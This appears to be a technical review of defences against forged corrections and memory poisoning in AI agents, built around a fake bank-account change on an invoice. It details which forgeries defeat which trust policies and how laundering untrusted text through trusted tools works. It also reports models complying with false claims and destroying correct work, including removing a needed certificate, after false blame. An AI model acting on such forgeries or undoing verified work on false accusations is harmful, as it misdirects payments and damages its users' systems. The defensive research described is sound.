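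None of these seven papers tested the strongest models now available. The newest commercial models they tested are Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.2, which Xu and colleagues used only in a small trial with irrelevant remarks. Current models may do considerably better. When Shao and colleagues gave two much newer models the reliability of each report, both combined the numbers almost perfectly. But an agent rarely gets such numbers and has to decide for itself how much a date or a source's name should count.

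### A test that could settle it

In the invoice case, the register's status and the repetition favour 4471, while the claimed date and the statement that the register is out of date favour 9026. The message also arrives last, which would favour 9026 in some models. A model's choice depends on the relative strength of these cues, so knowing how it reacts to each one separately isn't enough to predict that choice.

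A better test would give the agent one report of each account number and vary five things independently:

- **Arrival order.** Either number can arrive last.
- **Claimed date.** Either report can have the later date.
- **Origin.** Either number can come from the register, and the other then comes from the mail search.
- **The word "correction".** Either report can describe itself as a correction.
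- **Truth.** Either account can belong to the supplier.

This gives 2⁵ = 32 cases. Some are unusual but possible. For example, a correction may be dated earlier than the register entry it contradicts because a clerk confirmed the entry after the correction was sent.

The results would give each cue a weight. Let *A*, *D*, *O* and *C* stand for arrival order, date, origin and the word "correction". Each is +1 if it favours 4471 and −1 if it favours 9026. A simple model of the agent's choice is

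ln(*P*(4471)/*P*(9026)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*D* + *b*₃*O* + *b*₄*C*.

Suppose *b*₀ and *b*₁ are zero, and the weights are 0.8 for the date, 1.0 for the origin and 0.5 for the word "correction", so origin is the strongest cue. If only the date favors the mailed report, the log-odds are 0.2 and the agent chooses the register's number 55% of the time. If the mailed report also contains the word "correction", the log-odds fall to −0.3 and the agent chooses the register's number only 43% of the time. Researchers who tested one cue at a time could correctly identify origin as the strongest and still make the wrong prediction for this email. Cues may also interact, for example if the word "correction" has an effect only in the report that arrives last. Researchers can detect this by testing all combinations of cues.

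As with cases T and F, the transcript is the same whichever account is genuine, so the 32 cases contain only 16 different transcripts. An agent that doesn't check will be right half the time. The test should therefore let the agent call the supplier on a number already on file, which should return the true account. Researchers can then tell an agent that checks from one that has only found a better way to guess. They should record whether the agent pays, calls, asks the user or mentions the conflict. If its choices depend on which account is genuine before it checks, the test has accidentally revealed the answer.

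As controls, the researchers should swap the account numbers between cases, keep the wording the same and show each number once, so that repetition has no effect. They should include cases with equal dates and cases in which neither report uses the word "correction". They should also run the test with the reports in separate messages and with both in one return. The single return would show the origin only as text, so a third version should put that same text in separate messages. Comparing the three would separate the effect of the layout from that of the tool's name in the message header.

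With 100 invoices in each of the 32 cases, a model would make 3,200 choices for each layout. Each comparison of one cue would use all 3,200, with 1,600 on each side, giving a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points if the runs are independent. Because half the corrections are false by design, the overall loss in the test would not predict a company's actual loss. To predict that, the company would have to weight the 32 results by how often each case occurs in its records and mail.

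## Which policies withstand a forged correction?

A fair experiment varies the cues in a report independently, but a forger picks whichever combination is most likely to defeat the agent's policy. We therefore compare the policies by the easiest forgery that defeats each one. The table lists these forgeries for case F (the forged notice), along with each policy's result in case T (the genuine notice). The forger starts with access only to the mailbox. The entries assume the three tool returns and the reliabilities used earlier.

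| Policy | Least the forger needs in case F | What the agent does with the true correction in case T |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest arrival | One message that the agent reads last | Pays 9026, if it reads the notice last |
| Follow the latest claimed date | One message with a late enough date, true or false | Pays 9026 |
| Standard revision | One message | Pays 9026 |
| Credibility-limited revision | One message with a plausible claim | Pays 9026, if a change of bank counts as credible |
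| Weigh reports by their wording | Two confidently worded messages | Pays 4471 after one confident notice and 9026 after two |
| Follow the most frequent value | Three messages, against two reports of 4471 | Pays 4471 until a third notice arrives |
| Record reasons, and let any report withdraw a support | Two messages that withdraw the supports for 4471, and one that names 9026 | Has to choose between the invoice and the notice by some other rule |
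| Record reasons, and let only a source withdraw its own reports | Control of the register and of the supplier's verified channel | Pays 4471 until the clerk confirms the change |
| Rank the register above the mail | Control of the register | Pays 4471 until the clerk changes the entry |
| Cap each report's reliability by its channel, with a low cap for mail | Control of a channel with a high cap | Pays 4471 however many notices arrive |
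| Treat the message as half-credible | One message to stop the payment, but no message can redirect it | Pays neither account until someone checks |
| Phone the supplier on the number on file | Control of that phone line or of the stored number | Pays 9026 after the call |

If a few messages can redirect the payment, both the forger and the real supplier can redirect it. If no message can, the agent either keeps sending money to a closed account in case T or pays nobody until it gets new evidence. Only the phone call leads to the right payment in both cases.

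Some forgeries become easier if the assumptions change. A forger needs only one confident message if the invoice reader copied the register, and can take control of the register by persuading an agent with permission to edit it.

### Fifty false reports against four

Singh compared four of these policies in a simulation. Four trusted reports first established a true value. An attacker then sent 1, 3, 10 or 50 reports of a false value through a channel with a trust level of 0.2. The table shows how often the false value won in 400 trials per entry.

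| Policy | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-write-wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Most frequent value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliability judged by wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliability capped by provenance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The majority rule worked only when there were fewer false reports than the four true ones. Judging reports by their wording failed against even a single false report, presumably because the attacker's confident report was rated higher than the trusted statements. With two candidates, a report rated 0.96 outweighs four others if each is rated below about 0.69, and a true statement in plain language could easily score that low.

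The capped policy gives each report the reliability

*r* = min(provenance, content),

where the provenance score depends on the channel and the content score on the wording. A confident email with a content score of 0.96 still gets 0.2 if that is the limit for email. A hesitant note in a register with a limit of 0.95 might get 0.25. When Singh removed the limit and gave the false reports the same trust as the true ones, the attacks succeeded every time, so Bayesian updating gave no protection by itself.

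Every entry in the table is 0% or 100%, which suggests that the results follow almost directly from the rules and that the 400 trials add little. Singh also assigned the trust levels by hand, so the agent never had to decide how much to trust each channel. *Forget to Improve* (2026) describes a similar defence for small models, where checking the origin of entries kept injected ones from gaining priority in memory. It attributes the attacks' zero success rate to the design, since the check scored every injected entry below its threshold. The protection weakened gradually when attackers forged the origin.

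### Where the cap gives way

A cap of 0.5 makes each report worthless as evidence when there are two candidates, so any number of them changes nothing. Slightly above 0.5, each report counts for a little, and a forger can make up for that with volume. Suppose each of the four trusted reports has a reliability of 0.95. Together they give the true value odds of

(0.95/0.05)⁴ = 19⁴ = 130,321 to 1.

Each false report with a reliability of 0.55 divides these odds by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. After 58 independent false reports, the true value is still slightly ahead. After 59, their combined ratio is about 138,600, and the odds favor the false value by 1.06 to 1.

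| Cap on the false reports | Ratio for one report | Needed against four trusted reports | Needed against the register and the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 0.51 | 1.04 | 295 | 129 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 59 | 26 |
| 0.60 | 1.50 | 30 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 14 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 6 | 3 |

Singh likewise found that the defence held at any volume up to a channel trust of 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. A forger can easily send 59 emails, so a company that rates its mailbox at 0.55 because most of its mail is genuine has little protection.

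The arithmetic treats the messages as independent, which they aren't if one person wrote them all. An agent could count the whole mailbox as a single source, giving 59 messages the weight of one. But it would then also count genuine notices from the supplier and its bank as one report.

A cap well below 0.5 has problems of its own. At 0.2, a report is evidence *against* whatever it claims. A forger who knows this could send one message naming 9026, to make it a candidate, and then several confirming 4471. The register and the invoice put the odds at 171 to 1 in favor of 4471. The message naming 9026 raises these to 684 to 1, but each message confirming 4471 divides them by 4, so after five confirmations, 9026 leads by 1.5 to 1. Singh's simulation could not reveal this because every false report in it named the false value.

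With ten candidates, the neutral point is only 0.1, so each report capped at 0.2 multiplies the odds on its claim by 2.25, and a flood of forged reports can succeed again. The forger can add candidates by mentioning other account numbers. A developer can fix both problems by giving untrusted reports no weight on the disputed fact, instead of a low reliability. The policy then works like a fixed ranking of sources and has the same disadvantage in case T.

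### The price in true corrections

Singh measured an average fall in accuracy from 100% to 54% for true corrections from a low-trust channel. Accuracy fell to 21% where there were many unreliable reports, but only to 88% where conflicts were rare. A small demonstration with a coding assistant gave the same result for single messages. An assistant with an ordinary memory accepted a false claim from the web that the project had changed databases, but one with capped reliability did not. When a genuine correction came through a low-trust channel, only the ordinary assistant answered correctly.

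This trade-off is unavoidable as long as the agent uses only the original transcript, which is identical in T and F. Let *a* be the probability that the agent pays 9026 after reading it. The agent resists the forgery with probability 1 − *a* and acts on the true correction with probability *a*, so

resistance + openness = (1 − *a*) + *a* = 1.

Better ranking or weighing of the three returns can change *a* but not the sum of resistance and openness. New evidence can change the sum, because the transcripts for genuine and forged notices then differ. If the agent phones the supplier, and the call always confirms a genuine notice and misses one forgery in 100, resistance is 0.99 and openness is 1.

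*Utility Under Attack* gives a more extreme example of the same trade-off in an agent's long-term memory. The attack added 360 plainly worded false statements, about 1.2% of the stored text, and accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A filter that was good at detecting hidden instructions blocked none of the 360 because they contained no instructions. The remaining defence was in the search, which ranked each memory by the sum of two scores, one for its similarity to the question and one for the trustworthiness of its channel.

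At the system's original settings, untrusted memories lost 0.105 points because of the channel they came through, but the false statements gained about 0.19 by resembling the question. Accuracy under attack was 31.7%, hardly better than with no defence. Weighting trust more heavily raised the penalty to 0.245, cut the gain from similarity to about 0.14, and increased accuracy to 47.5%.

When the true evidence itself came through an untrusted channel, the heavier weight cut accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2% even without an attack, because the search returned none of the evidence for any of the 120 questions. The agent at least admitted that it didn't know in 96.2% of its answers. *Utility Under Attack* proposes limiting the share of search results that untrusted memories can occupy, but does not test this. With such a limit, the agent would see both account numbers and still have to choose between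 them.

Forged messages often differ from genuine ones in some way, so a program that looks for suspicious text can do better than a sum of 1. Louck (2026) tested how much better in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*. A language model scored each stored item from 0 to 100 for malice, and the agent ignored items that scored above a threshold. The test used three models, 81 attacks disguised as trusted content and 27 legitimate actions.

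| Threshold | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed | Resistance + openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3.7% | 33.3% | 1.30 |
| 20 | 18.5% | 85.2% | 1.67 |
| 75 | 25.9% | 100.0% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 55.6% | 100.0% | 1.44 |

The scores were evidently informative, but no threshold stopped every attack without also blocking every legitimate action. The sums also overstate the judge's contribution, because 44% of the attacks failed even at the most lenient setting. A forger who copied a genuine notice word for word would remove any advantage the judge had.

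Louck's defence lets an agent act on a value from an untrusted source only if two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves that specific action. For a payment, the two sources might be a company registry and a confirmation from the bank. This rule stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate action that had such support. When the agent had no way to approve outside information, attacks still failed, but its success on its tasks fell from 96% to 77%. The agent could therefore use outside information because it had additional evidence, not because it read the original message better. In case T, where no trusted source supports 9026 yet, the agent would have to ask the user.

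A defence may do little harm when nobody is attacking. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences on ordinary conversations from the LoCoMo memory benchmark. In the most active one, a language model withheld any retrieved memory it judged untrustworthy. It withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, and a blind audit found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled removals. Yet accuracy changed by just +0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to +3.8. A defence can evidently make many mistakes without much effect on the answers if most of the withheld memories are unimportant. These results are little evidence of how trusting only certain channels would affect accuracy, because all the messages counted as coming from the user and the provenance check never blocked anything.

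### Admission to a shared memory

A forged correction does more damage if an agent saves it where other agents will read it. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied rules for deciding which claims may enter a shared store. Teams of six agents read invented sources and proposed claims over six rounds. Another model then answered a question using only the shared store. The researchers ran 100 scenarios with each of four models: three small open ones and Claude Opus 5.

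When all claims were admitted, the final model gave a false answer in 32% to 47% of scenarios. A rule that admitted only claims with fresh, uncontradicted support from an authoritative type of source cut this to between 6% and 9%. With that rule, the model still gave the true answer in 58% to 65% of the scenarios that had one, compared with 65% to 77% when all claims were admitted. Rules that removed copies and required two independent sources did worse than the authority rule on both measures, with 11% to 18% false answers and at most 17% true ones. They rejected most true claims because few had a second source.

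The best rule depended on how the source was labelled. In some scenarios, an agent received a false claim and a copy of it. The table gives the share of false answers, averaged over the four models, for exact copies, reworded copies labelled as web text, and reworded copies labelled as register documents.

| Admission rule | Exact copy | Reworded, web | Reworded, register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative source type | 0% | 0% | 70% |
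| Two independent sources | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Majority of cited sources | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Language model as judge | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Admit everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |

A forger who can only write to the mailbox can defeat the two-source rule by rewording a message, but needs a false label to defeat the source-type rule. Li and colleagues also tested a version of the two-source rule that was given perfect information about which claims were copies. It rejected every copy, but admitted 95% of the false claims that had independent support and 90% of the true ones. Two sources can make the same mistake independently, so identifying every copy isn't enough to determine which claims are true.

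When the store held a false claim and no true one, the final model repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases. It had no other source, so its only good alternative was to say it didn't know. When one true claim was also present, the model gave only the false answer in 15% of cases and named both values in another 29%. An agent that replaces 4471 with 9026 in the register therefore does more harm than one that records both with their sources, because the next agent won't see a conflict. None of the rules could remove a claim once it was in the store, so all 1,695 false claims that entered it stayed.

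### How agents respond to false claims

The forger can also mislead an agent about what to do. In *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) inserted misleading statements into 197 multi-turn tool-use tasks. Some statements came from the user and recommended an unsuitable function. Others appeared in a tool's output as a policy note that contradicted the user's request. An agent counted as complying if it called the suggested function in the same turn.

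The eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, complied with 36.3% of the user's confident statements, 27.7% of the hedged ones and 27.8% of the tool's notes. The confident wording added no evidence but made compliance almost a third more likely. The comparison between user and tool is less controlled, because the notes appeared only at steps where the agent could change data, while the user's statements also appeared at other steps.

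Agents sometimes complied with the tool's note and still completed the task. They complied in 14.5% of cases where they succeeded both with and without the note, and in 57.1% of cases where the note turned success into failure. A test that checks only the final result would miss the unnecessary function calls in the successful runs. In the worst condition for each model, the success rate fell by an average of 16.9 percentage points and by as much as 23.4.

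Unlike a misleading suggestion, a false accusation gives the agent a reason to undo correct work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models on 365 tasks. In every scored run, the work was correct before someone blamed it for a later problem. The files contained evidence supporting the work, but the facts needed to settle the accusation were in systems the agent couldn't reach. The right response was therefore to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. The researchers measured damage by replaying later events, such as attempts to connect to a website, and checking whether any failed.

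| Model | Accepted the blame | Damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

Sonnet and Opus damaged the work more than twice as often as they accepted the blame. In about 59% of their damaging runs, they cited the evidence supporting the work before they changed it. Qwen3.5-9B usually accepted the blame first. In one task, an infrastructure lead blamed a fault on a website's approved security certificate. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the secure site needed the certificate and had no replacement, but removed it anyway. Three other models kept the certificate and asked the provider to check.

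The channel mattered here too. When the accusation was in the project's own instructions or notes, agents accepted it and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs. Accusations from someone in authority also did more harm on average than those that relied on urgency or supposed evidence. Agents that had done and verified the work themselves in the same session used evidence to resist the accusation about 7 percentage points less often than agents that had inherited the work, although the average damage was about the same.

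Mao and colleagues tried three remedies with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3. Without them, the two models together damaged 41.9% of the work. An instruction to find new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work reduced this to 13.2%. A program that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed again reduced it to 11.9%, and a version that blocked these actions only when the agent seemed to be giving in or ignoring evidence reduced it to 10.8%. The instruction was best at stopping agents from accepting the blame, while the programs also prevented damage after agents had accepted it.

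Every accusation in the experiment was false, so an agent that never changed finished work would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show how many justified complaints the remedies would have blocked. If someone complains that a payment to 4471 went astray, an agent following the evidence rule would leave the account number unchanged in both case T and case F until it had evidence to cite. In case T, the supplier could provide that evidence by confirming the new account when the company phones.

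## Can an agent know where a report came from?

An agent can rank the register above the mail, cap the weight of anything from the mailbox, or let only a report's source withdraw it. Each policy depends on knowing the report's origin (whoever first made the claim), but the header of a tool return gives only the channel (the tool that delivered the text). Knowing the channel is almost enough to identify the origin for a register that one clerk maintains, but not for a mailbox that anyone can write to.

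### How a report loses its origin

Suppose a user asks the agent on Monday to summarise the week's mail, and the agent saves the note "supplier now takes payment at 9026". When another session searches the notes on Friday, it finds a sentence in the agent's own words, with nothing to show that it came from an email and not the register. A cache that stores answers without their sources has the same problem. Even a register entry may not show its origin, since a clerk could have copied it from an email without calling the supplier.

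Lupascu and Lupascu (2026) observe in *ElephantBroker* that memory systems usually treat all retrieved memories as equally trustworthy, whether they came from a verified tool output or an unconfirmed remark. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) distinguish where a stored item came from (its provenance) from what permits it to influence an action (its authority). For example, an agent may know that a number came from an email in March but have no rule about whether emails can change payments.

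Even a more capable model can't recover an origin that nobody recorded. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, argues that the data system has to record such facts when it produces a result. In one example, an agent asks how many accounts were reachable from a given account in March and receives the first 100 of 343 results. If the system also returns the total, a simple program can reject the answer "100". If the system has recorded which data the answer used, it can flag the saved answer when someone later corrects that data.

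### Laundering through a trusted tool

Laundering means passing untrusted content through a trusted tool so that it appears to come from that tool. Singh tested it against the policy that caps each report's reliability by its channel. The attacker sent false reports through a trusted tool that had taken in the attacker's text. The attack succeeded every time when the reports received the tool's high trust level, as if there were no cap, and never when they kept the low trust level of their origin. Singh's demonstration with a coding assistant gave the same results.

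Singh described the tracking that would preserve the original trust level but did not build it. The test relied on advance knowledge of which content the attacker had written, so the result shows how much tracking would help, but not whether an agent can do it.

The register and the invoice together give odds of 171 to 1 in favour of 4471. If the agent assumes its own notes are as reliable as the register (0.95) and treats them as independent, two notes based on the thief's messages change the odds to 2.1 to 1 in favour of 9026.

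Louck tested three ways to make an untrusted claim look trustworthy: the agent summarises it, a trusted tool repeats it, or the attacker plants several copies that seem to confirm one another. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against eight models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Track origins within a session but trust saved memory | 84% | 68% |
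| Judge the content | 0% | 68% |
| Follow recorded links between memories | 0% | 47% |
| Bind each memory to its origin | 0% | 0% |

The defence that follows links failed when a summary lost its link to the original email. In a further test with three models, Louck made this defence block any action whose links were inconclusive. This cut the success rate of summarised attacks from 78% to 0%, but also blocked every legitimate action with inconclusive links. Attacks repeated by a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time, because the link to that tool was genuine. Once every origin label is correct, the rule almost guarantees the zeros in the last row, so the failures of the other defences are more informative.

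### Carrying a label from entry to action

A program can preserve origins in three steps. It gives each piece of data a trust level when it enters, gives anything derived from that data the lowest level among its inputs, and checks the level before the agent acts. If *I*(*x*) is the trust level of *x*, then a value *y* derived from *x*₁, …, *xₙ* has the level

*I*(*y*) = min(*I*(*x*₁), …, *I*(*xₙ*)).

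A tool that requires level *m* accepts *y* only if *I*(*y*) ≥ *m*. Here is the rule applied to the invoice, with a payment tool that requires a high level for the account number:

| Step | Result | Trust level |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the supplier in the register | 4471 | High |
| Search the mail | The message naming 9026 | Low |
| Extract the number from the message | 9026 | Low, from the message |
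| Summarise everything about the supplier | A note with both numbers | Low, because one input was low |
| Save the note and retrieve it next week | The same note | Low, because the level is stored with it |
| Pay the number the register returned | Payment to 4471 | Allowed |
| Pay a number taken from the note | No payment | Refused |

The program refuses even 4471 if the agent takes it from the note.

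Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built a system that works this way across sessions. In their example, an agent stores an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday a user asks it to pay the invoice. The model that plans Tuesday's work receives only a description of the stored item. The program retrieves the contents and their original label during execution. A summary of a low-trust email remains low-trust.

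The system also tracks decisions. Suppose a plan holds the payment if the mail mentions a new account and otherwise pays 4471. Whether the agent pays then depends on the mail, even though the number doesn't. Girrens and Wang's rule gives both branches the low level of the condition, so the program would reject this plan. A company that wants its agent to hold payments after suspicious messages would have to make an exception for that decision.

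Such strictness reduces the number of tasks the system completes. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tool-use tasks with planted attacks, no attack succeeded against the system, but turning on the label checks lowered its task completion rate from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version with several requests per session, 0.2% of attacks succeeded and completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on something it read in an email or on a web page, and the checks rejected plans that did this.

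The rule has to be strict because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context a language model used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem and notes that, for now, a model's output has to carry the labels of everything the model read. Over a long task, nearly everything ends up at the lowest level. The paper suggests estimating how much each input influenced the output. An answer based on the register might then keep a high level even if the model had also read an email.

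Many existing tools supply no labels. *APPA* (2026) handles their results by combining the known labels and keeping a list of sources whose labels are missing. The agent can then continue with intermediate work instead of stopping at the first unlabelled result.

### Records that keep their origin

*MemLineage* (2026) describes a memory in which each writer signs its entries, a log exposes later tampering, and a graph records how strongly earlier entries influenced each new one. A signature proves who wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since. If the agent signs Monday's note about 9026, the signature is valid even though the claim came from the thief. The graph is meant to link the note to the thief, but it keeps that link only while the estimated influence stays above a threshold.

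Louck's design labels each memory by the channel it came from when the memory is written, so it doesn't need to estimate influence. Nothing in the text can raise that label. A tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all its inputs were trusted. If the agent gives the thief's email to an approved document formatter, the output is therefore still untrusted. The user can approve a payment based on untrusted information, but the approval works once, for one account and one amount, and becomes void if either changes.

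Louck also ran this design on Mem0, a commercial memory system that rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in half the runs without the defence and in none of the 96 runs with it. The agent performed the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions in both cases. The rewriting did not remove the labels because a separate program kept them.

The design assumes that each channel is what it appears to be. If a thief takes over a trusted source, its reports will carry the wrong label. Requiring two independent trusted sources protects against the takeover of one, but attackers who controlled two succeeded in 67% of Louck's trials. They succeeded just as often with two sources that shared an upstream system, unless the program counted the pair as one. A supplier register and a payment list exported from it should therefore count as one source. A program that matches values to records could also fail to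 trace an account number that the agent pieced together from several fragments.

### Rules in code outside the model

*Trident* (2026) divides the work among three language models. One plans the actions but never reads untrusted text, another reads that text but cannot call tools, and a third writes the task's rules before any mail is opened. An ordinary program checks every output. The security guarantees, which the researchers proved with the proof checker Lean, depend on this program and not on the models behaving well.

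In their main example, which is close to ours, a user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email that contains an invoice and the line "our bank details have changed". The program accepts an account number only from the company's vendor records, so the new number can't reach the payment tool. The amount can come from the email, since no trusted record contains it, but it can't exceed a fixed cap.

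The planning model still needs to learn something from the email. It can ask questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether there is an invoice (yes or no) and which of three approved vendors sent it. These answers carry log₂ 2 = 1 bit and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so the email can choose among six combinations. If the company allows at most *β* bits of answers and *σ* bits of success or failure signals, an attacker can select among at most

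2^(*β* + *σ*)

courses of action, assuming everything else stays the same.

On 45 tasks in which the agent's plan had to depend on untrusted content, the system completed 54% to 74% under attack, depending on the model. No tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed exceptional actions. The researchers set the limits on information too high to take effect, so the results don't show how much a tight limit would lower the completion rates. The system also treats anything an earlier agent task wrote as untrusted, so a thief can't use the agent to edit the register and then rely on the new entry.

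In case T, where the supplier really has changed banks, the program refuses to pay 9026 until someone changes the vendor record. It doesn't prompt the user, and it returns only a failure message to the planning model. A company using this design would need another way to notice that a supplier may have changed banks.

Labels also protect specific values better than they protect judgements. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) identifies judgements about untrusted text as the least developed part of agent security. A program can guarantee that an account number came from the register, but not that the model correctly judged which supplier an email was about or whether it needed a phone call.

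### Who may correct which record

Even if the agent knows who made a claim, that person may have no business making it. A rival firm could write under its own name that the supplier has closed account 4471. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, use "standing" for a speaker's entitlement to make a claim about a particular subject. Their rule lets speaker *s* make a claim of type *p* about subject *u* if

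*s* = *u* or *s* ∈ Authority(*p*),

where Authority(*p*) is the set of people or organisations entitled to make that type of claim about others. The rule doesn't require anyone to determine whether the claim is true.

One experiment tested agents choosing between two software packages. In 72 cases, one publisher falsely wrote in its package description that the competing package was no longer under development, or made a similar false claim. The publisher used its own account and gave the agent no instructions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 72 cases, even when the prompt attributed each description to its publisher. A warning that claims about other packages were unverified reduced this to 51, and deleting the false sentence reduced it to zero. When a valid signature was added, the model still chose the dishonest publisher's package in 69 of 72 cases,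 and in half of its replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

On 13 other models, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of choices. Success ranged from 0 of 24 choices for GPT-5.5 to 63 of 72 for Mistral Nemo, with Claude Opus 5 at 10 of 24. Deleting the false sentence stopped all but 44 of the 426 successful attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and gpt-oss-120b, deleting only sentences that failed the standing check stopped 130 of 131 successful attacks, and it changed none of 348 ordinary choices by gpt-oss-120b. However, the rule can suppress a true warning, such as one from a security researcher who finds a flaw in somebody else's package, unless the platform has given that researcher authority over such claims.

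For the invoice, a company could set the following rules:

| Claim | Route | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier gives its own new account | A portal with a verified login, or a call to the number on file | Yes |
| Someone writing as the supplier gives a new account | Ordinary email | Unknown, because anyone could have written it |
| A colleague gives the supplier's new account | Ordinary email | No, but the colleague can ask the clerk to check |
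| Another supplier reports that 4471 has closed | The portal | No |
| The clerk corrects a typing error | The register | Yes |
| The supplier's bank reports that 4471 has closed | An authenticated message from the bank | Yes for the closure, but not for the new account |

The thief writes as the supplier, so an agent that identified the sender from the message text would conclude that the supplier was describing its own account. The agent has to identify the sender from the route by which the message arrived. With a portal, the supplier in case T can put its correction into effect without waiting for a clerk, while the thief in case F can't log in.

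A speaker with standing can still make a false claim. The supplier may mistype its own account number, or a thief may steal its password. Under the rule, the agent accepts whatever an authenticated speaker says about itself, so it should phone the supplier before making a large first payment to a new account.

### When a withdrawn record comes back

Even after the supplier has moved through the proper route, the old entry for 4471 is still a genuine record from a trusted source. Many memory systems keep such entries and mark them as revoked, so that users can look up the past. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether five of these systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) keep revoked entries away from agents.

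The researchers stored an old policy and its replacement in each system. For example, an old rule allowed one reviewer to approve a software release, while the new rule prohibited this. They then asked an ordinary question, passed the retrieved text to a model and let it choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran ten trials for each combination of nine scenarios and nine models.

Two of the systems returned the revoked policy along with the new one, and both ranked the revoked policy first every time. Graphiti did this by default, but mem0 did so only after the researchers switched off its normal filter. Both systems reported which policy was revoked, but the researchers gave the models only the text of the policies, as applications normally do, so the models had no direct way to tell which policy was current. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). The rates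 ranged from 15.0% to 60.0%, and models from the more capable tier were not consistently safer.

| Measure | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Tell the model to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Block actions that conflict with current policy | 18.1% |
| Remove revoked records before the model sees them | 0% |

Removing revoked records works only if the system has marked them. When the researchers supplied both policies as ordinary text and left each system to detect the change, Zep marked the old policy in six of nine scenarios, Graphiti in four and the others in none. Zep doesn't expose the mark to applications, so they can't filter by it.

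Checking where the revoked policy came from wouldn't help, because the company itself wrote it. The agent also needs to know whether a record is still in force. Shen and colleagues built a program that removes revoked records and looks for contradictions among the rest. An early version treated search results as if they were in chronological order. With one system, this version removed the current policy and kept the old one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The revised version keeps both records and reports the conflict when it can't determine which is older.

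Enforcing revocations also gives more power to whoever can make them, so the rule that only a source may withdraw its own reports has to cover revocations too. Otherwise, one email could hide the correct account from every later agent.

### What remains possible on the open web

A company can authenticate its suppliers and clerks, but most of the web has nothing comparable. The program that fetches a page can record the address and time. That record shows where the text was found, but not who first made the claim or whether that person knew anything about it. A page may copy another page or publish text from anonymous users. If every page gets the lowest trust level, the labels don't help the agent choose between two conflicting pages.

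Louck and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied an existing label-based defence to software packages. The strict setting blocked all 348 ordinary choices because every package name came from an untrusted search, while the permissive setting allowed them all but stopped none of the attacks.

An agent can still use web content where a mistake would do little harm or where something else limits the damage. It can quote a page and name it as the source, although Louck notes that false content may still bias the answer. It can use a page to choose among options the company has already approved, just as it could use the caterer's email to pick one of three vendors. Some websites also verify part of their content's origin. A package registry records which account published each description, which is enough to stop one publisher from making claims about another's package.

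A web page can also give the agent a reason to check. If a news site reports that another company has bought the supplier, the agent can call the supplier on the number already on file and ask whether its bank details have changed. The report doesn't have to be reliable to justify the call, and any new account number would come from the supplier.
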